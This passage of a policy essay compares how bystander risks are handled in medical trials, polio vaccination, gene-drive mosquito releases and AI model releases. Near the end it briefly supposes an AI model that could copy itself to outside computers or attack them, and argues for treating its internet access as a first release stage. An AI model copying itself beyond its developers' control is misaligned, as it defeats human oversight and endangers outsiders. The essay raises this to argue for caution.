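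This is persuasive when the risks and benefits fall on roughly the same people. Suppose instead that a town of 10,000 votes on a plant worth £500 a year to each of 9,800 residents. The other 200 live beside it, and each would face an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death every year. The town might well vote yes, even though the plant would kill one of the 200 about every five years. A cost-benefit analysis wouldn't protect them either, because the town would gain about £24 million for each death, far more than governments usually spend to prevent one.

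Limiting the risk to any one person would protect the 200, as would offering to buy their houses at a generous price. Van de Poel's conditions on fairness and compensation support both measures but include no figures for either. Without such a limit, being able to vote does little to protect the minority.

It is also hard to decide who should vote. Steel discusses a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The trial could affect gay men who weren't in it, for instance if bacteria became resistant to the drug. But resistant bacteria would endanger everyone who is sexually active, so there is no natural limit on who should vote. Steel therefore prefers to leave such decisions to democratic states, which represent the widest range of people.

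Some governments clearly don't represent the people at risk. Steel compares a community under such a government to an unconscious patient with no family, whom doctors treat if the need is urgent and the patient would be unlikely to object. On this view, even where nobody can give permission for the community, researchers could test roof coatings that keep houses cool, since few people want to suffer from heat. They should be far more reluctant if the work is controversial. The comparison is reasonable for roofs, but it lets researchers judge what other people would accept, and researchers have an interest in concluding that people would accept the work.

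### Bystanders in medical research

Medical research sometimes endangers bystanders too. Gene therapies often use modified viruses, which patients may shed. In some HIV studies, participants stop taking their medicines to test whether an experimental cure has worked, and may then infect their partners. *Third-Party Risks in Research* (Hausman, 2007) describes an ethics committee at the University of Wisconsin that considered whether surgeons could give a dying patient a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the liver might have brought a new infectious disease into the human population. The committee assessed only the risk to the patient, after being assured that other parties knew about the wider danger.

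American research rules contain little about people who are affected by a trial but not enrolled in it, apart from fetuses and newborns. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that ethics committees consider risks to non-participants when these exceed the risks of daily life. As a precedent, it cites the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left men's syphilis untreated for decades. The government later paid reparations to the men and to their infected partners and children. Practice elsewhere varies widely. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* finds that some guidelines and studies give bystanders little or no consideration, while others protect them more than participants.

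Researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers with Zika, a virus that can damage a fetus, to speed up work on a vaccine. In 2017 a panel advised the US National Institutes of Health not to proceed for the time being. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the report of a government workshop, explains that the panel thought volunteers could accept their own risk. But nobody knew how long they might remain infectious to sexual partners, so the panel could not be confident that the risk to others was near zero. It also doubted the trial's value, because vaccine developers did not plan to wait for the results.

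Holly Fernandez Lynch, a panel member, later argued at the workshop that "near zero" may be too strict, because researchers can sometimes enrol people without consent if the risk is no greater than in everyday life, and bystanders need no more protection than those participants. Accident law is looser still, since it lets people impose reasonable risks on strangers. Nir Eyal, who chaired the discussion, asked whether too much protection for bystanders could stop HIV cure research from succeeding. Another speaker, Jonathan Herington, pointed out that cancelling a study may simply move the risk to people who have the disease.

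Speakers also disagreed about who should decide. Jonathan Kimmelman, who had published on the problem in 2005, wanted ethics committees to ask whether a study endangers bystanders and whether anyone is managing the danger, and to have the plan changed if nobody is. He also wanted researchers to track and report harm to bystanders. Daniel Hausman agreed that people with neither information nor a choice have at least as strong a claim to protection as participants, but he thought ethics committees were poorly suited to the job. In his 2007 article, Hausman notes that the committees review only research on people, although work on plants or nanotechnology can also endanger outsiders, and that they have no way to coordinate their decisions or make general policy. He thinks people at risk should have some voice in the rules and that only representative institutions can give them one.

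The two positions suit different risks. A local committee can judge whether a participant might infect a partner and what precautions to require, but a government should decide whether to accept a small chance of a new epidemic.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the dispute by containing the risk. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes keeping infected volunteers in strict isolation, which can reduce the risk to other people to almost zero and remove the need for those people's consent. Isolation takes up the volunteers' time and restricts their freedom. Researchers have also run malaria studies in cities that lack the mosquitoes needed to spread the parasite, according to *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies*.

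### The live polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus, which multiplies in a child's gut. The child sheds it for several weeks and can pass it to family and neighbours. Most of them benefit, because the weakened virus can immunise them too, but very rarely the virus paralyses someone. From 1980 to 1994, doctors in the United States gave about 300 million doses, and officials confirmed 125 cases of paralysis caused by the vaccine. At least 46 of those paralysed had caught the virus from others. No trial could have measured a risk of about 1 in 2.4 million doses, and following only the vaccinated children would have missed many cases.

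A larger danger appears where few children are immune. The vaccine virus can then pass from child to child for a year or more and regain its ability to paralyse. In a well-vaccinated city it soon runs out of people to infect, so a trial there would not reveal this harm. In 2016 countries stopped routinely giving type 2, one of the vaccine's three strains, because the wild type 2 virus had died out. Children born later had little protection against type 2, and vaccine-derived type 2 viruses spread among them. In 2020 these viruses paralysed more than 1,000 people.

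In 2017, researchers tested two candidates for a more stable type 2 polio vaccine on 30 adults in Antwerp. Each adult received one of the candidates, and each group stayed in a purpose-built village of cabins for 28 days so that the virus could not spread through the city. Later trials let vaccinated people go home, and health workers have since given more than a billion doses of one of the candidates. Its virus is much less likely than the older vaccine's to regain the ability to cause disease, but it has also started some outbreaks.

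Polio also provides a precedent for compensation. A 1986 American law created a fund for people injured by vaccines, and a tax on each dose pays for it. The law covers people who never took the oral polio vaccine but caught polio from someone who had. This is practical because laboratories can tell the vaccine virus from the wild one.

### Harms that depend on how many people use a product

Vaccine-derived polio is an example of interference, in which one person's outcome depends on whether other people are exposed. The rule of three assumes that each person's harm is independent of everyone else's. When that assumption is false, even a very large trial can give false reassurance.

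Suppose a harm begins only when a tenth of a country's people use a product, and 300,000 of the country's 300 million people, or one in a thousand, take part in a trial. If none of them comes to harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1 in 100,000. That limit holds only while one person in a thousand uses the product, so it gives no information about the risk when one in ten does. The same would be true of a trial in a country ten times as large. A trial with 300 users in a town of 3,000 could reveal the harm, despite being a thousand times smaller, if the harm depends on the share of users in the same town.

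Interference can also make a control group misleading. *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others* (2020) discusses trials in which people who get a treatment compete with those who don't for something scarce, such as a ventilator or a grade. For example, if 1,000 people apply for 100 similar jobs, each has a 10% chance. Researchers then give a random half of them an AI writing tool that doubles an applicant's chance relative to someone without it. The users get about 67 of the jobs and the others about 33, so their chances are 13.3% and 6.7%. The trial correctly shows that users do twice as well, but if everyone gets the tool, each applicant's chance returns to 10%. Half of the apparent benefit came from the control group doing worse than if no one had the tool.

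### Randomising whole communities

Researchers can reduce this problem with a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole towns, schools or hospitals to receive a product or go without. They then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who never used the product. In the example above, the apparent benefit would disappear because towns with the writing tool would have no more people in work than towns without it.

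The price is a much larger trial. People in the same town resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information than someone from a new town would. If a trial includes N people in towns of m people each, it is worth about as much as a trial of

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent people, where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between towns. With 20 towns of 1,000 people and a ρ of only 0.01, the 20,000 participants are worth about 1,820. Studying 10,000 people in each of the 20 towns raises this only to about 1,980. Studying 200 towns of 1,000 people, for the same total of 200,000, raises it to about 18,200.

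The towns also have to be separate, because the product's effects spread to the comparison towns if residents commute or the product works online. Consent is also difficult, because a resident has no practical way to opt out of something that changes the whole town. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* counts people as research subjects if researchers deliberately affect them by changing their environment, so these residents would still be entitled to protection.

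Comparing towns doesn't help with a harm that would reach all of them. A virus from a transplanted organ could become permanently established in humans only once, so the population at risk would count as a single observation, however many billions of people it contained. After one trial without a disaster, the exact formula behind the rule of three puts the upper limit on the probability of disaster at 95%. Treating ten quiet years as ten independent trials lowers the limit to 26% a year, which is still too high to be reassuring. A product that changes every few months doesn't even provide ten comparable years.

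A stopping rule doesn't help either, because it takes effect only after the first harm. Researchers have to estimate how often a disaster would happen from indirect evidence, such as near misses, laboratory tests of each step that could lead to it, and mathematical models.

### The WHO's pathway for modified mosquitoes

Genetically modified mosquitoes combine many of these difficulties. Researchers hope to fight malaria and dengue by shrinking mosquito populations or making them less able to carry disease. Once the mosquitoes are released, people living nearby cannot decline to take part. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) adapts the four phases of drug testing to this problem.

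| Phase | New drug | Modified mosquito |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few dozen volunteers | The laboratory and large indoor cages |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Outdoor cages, or a small release at an isolated site |
| 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients, with a control group | A series of larger open releases, the later ones measuring disease in people |
| 4 | Anyone with a prescription | Use in public health programmes |

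Much of this pathway comes from drug testing. Researchers decide beforehand which results will allow the next step. Independent monitors follow the trials, and trials that measure disease in people also need a data and safety monitoring board. Surveillance continues in Phase 4, as in pharmacovigilance, but also covers the environment. The pathway is stricter than American drug law in one respect, because a national authority must approve each move to a new phase, while a single IND can cover all three phases of a drug's trials.

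The largest change is that mosquito trials progress by removing barriers between the insects and the outside world, rather than by adding people as drug trials do. The World Health Organization also limits individual consent to people who give blood samples or identifiable information. For everyone else in or near the trial site, it recommends engaging the community and getting its authorisation. The safety standard is also comparative. One proposed test is whether the mosquitoes cause more harm than existing control methods, such as insecticides, and regulators should also weigh the harm of doing nothing.

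Staged exposure works reasonably well for "self-limiting" mosquitoes, whose modification dies out unless researchers keep releasing more. The first field trials used males that could not reproduce, and male mosquitoes don't bite. If something goes wrong, researchers can stop the releases and wait for the modification to die out.

A gene drive removes that safeguard. A mosquito has two copies of each chromosome and normally passes a gene found on only one of them to half its offspring. The best-studied kind of gene drive makes an enzyme that cuts the copy without the drive, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so nearly all the offspring inherit it (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024, *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*).

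A simple model shows why a small release is no protection. Let q be the share of chromosomes that carry the drive. If the copying never fails and the drive doesn't harm its carriers, a parent passes on a chromosome without the drive only when both of its own copies lack it. The share in the next generation is therefore

1 − (1 − q)².

Starting from 1%, the drive reaches 15% after four generations, 47% after six and 92% after eight. Releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes delays this by just over three generations. Real drives copy less reliably and can meet resistance, but the number released still has a limited effect on how many mosquitoes eventually carry the drive.

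The World Health Organization accepts that separate phases may be impossible for such drives once they leave the laboratory, and describes a continuum of expanding releases instead. The main safety decision comes before the first mosquitoes go outdoors. Where the target species lives in the wild, researchers should treat even an outdoor cage as the first stage of release, because a few escaped insects could establish the drive. The first open release should be somewhere isolated, though isolation can't guarantee containment. Researchers should also consider testing a self-limiting version first, to learn what they can while they can still stop.

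A drug trial can generally end early without making the participants worse off. But ending a gene drive trial without cause after the first small release may be undesirable, because the drive would continue to spread and nobody would be monitoring its longer-term effects.

Some results of a gene drive release are easier to measure than those of a drug. Connolly and colleagues note that wild mosquitoes don't carry the drive beforehand, so researchers could track its spread without control sites. To find out whether malaria falls, though, researchers would want to compare randomly chosen communities, and a successful drive will eventually reach those meant to go without it. Connolly and colleagues reported that developers hoped to begin field trials within five years. Later in 2024, Ogoyi, Njagi and colleagues noted in *Post-release monitoring pathway for the deployment of gene drive-modified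 mosquitoes* that nobody had direct experience of assessing the risks of such a release.

Community approval can also conflict with national approval. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government halted the work of Target Malaria, a project developing gene drives. Days earlier, the project had released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in a village that had agreed to host them. A gene drive could also spread into countries that have not agreed to it. When the World Health Organization wrote its guidance, there was no standard procedure for handling this beyond the Cartagena Protocol, an international biosafety agreement.

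### Users of AI and everyone else

Harms to the users of an AI system fit the drug model fairly well. A developer could enrol volunteers, as in the study of long chatbot conversations described earlier, and exclude children and people with a history of psychosis. Companies usually do much less, and commonly run A/B tests under general terms of service, which few people read. But nothing about the technology prevents them from enrolling people properly.

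Limiting a release to a small group of users gives much less protection to the victims of cyberattacks. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a model to attack hospitals. A first release to 1,000 randomly chosen users has only about a 1% chance of including an attacker, while a service with 500 million users would have about 5,000 of them. The same arithmetic applies to rare side effects, but a side effect harms only the patient who took the drug, while a single attacker can disrupt a dozen hospitals. Attackers also seek out models that help them, whereas vulnerable patients don't seek out drugs that will harm them. Informed consent doesn't protect the victims, because the attacker is the one consenting and is willing to put them at risk.

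For this kind of harm, the mosquito pathway is a better guide than the phases of a drug trial. A developer can stage access by who can use a model, what it will do for them and which systems it can reach. Anthropic partly followed this approach when it released Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The number of users still matters for finding faults in ordinary use, but it is a poor measure of the danger to outsiders.

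Interference affects AI harms as well. If a popular model puts the same subtle flaw into much of the code it writes, attackers have little reason to look for the flaw while one program in a thousand contains it, but a strong reason once a third do. A limited release would therefore reveal no attacks. Researchers could search code the model writes for shared flaws before attackers do.

Randomising communities could work for some uses of AI. A government could introduce an AI tutor in randomly chosen school districts and compare the results of all pupils there, including those who never use it, with results in other districts. This would not work for a model that helps hackers, because a hacker in one city can attack a hospital in another.

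Publishing a model's weights resembles releasing a gene drive because limiting how many people first receive them doesn't limit how many eventually have them. If a model could copy itself to outside computers or attack them, its developer should treat giving it internet access as the first stage of release, even if only employees can use it. The WHO treats outdoor cages the same way.

American ethics committees are not set up to approve risks to bystanders. *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, from PRIM&R, an association for research ethics professionals, points out that under federal rules the committees should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. It gives the example of a 2017 study that claimed to recognise people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, which critics feared repressive governments could use. By van de Poel's standard,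 a democratically legitimised body, such as a legislature or an agency acting under its laws, should decide whether to allow such risks. At present, American developers mostly decide for themselves. Even mandatory approval would leave out many of the people at risk, because an attacker can use an American model against a hospital in a country that had no say in its release.

Compensation would be easier to arrange than consent. By the time a hospital discovers a break-in, the developer may have deleted the logs that could show whether its model had helped. A fund like the US vaccine injury fund, financed by a levy on developers, could compensate victims of AI-assisted attacks without making them prove which company's model the attacker used.
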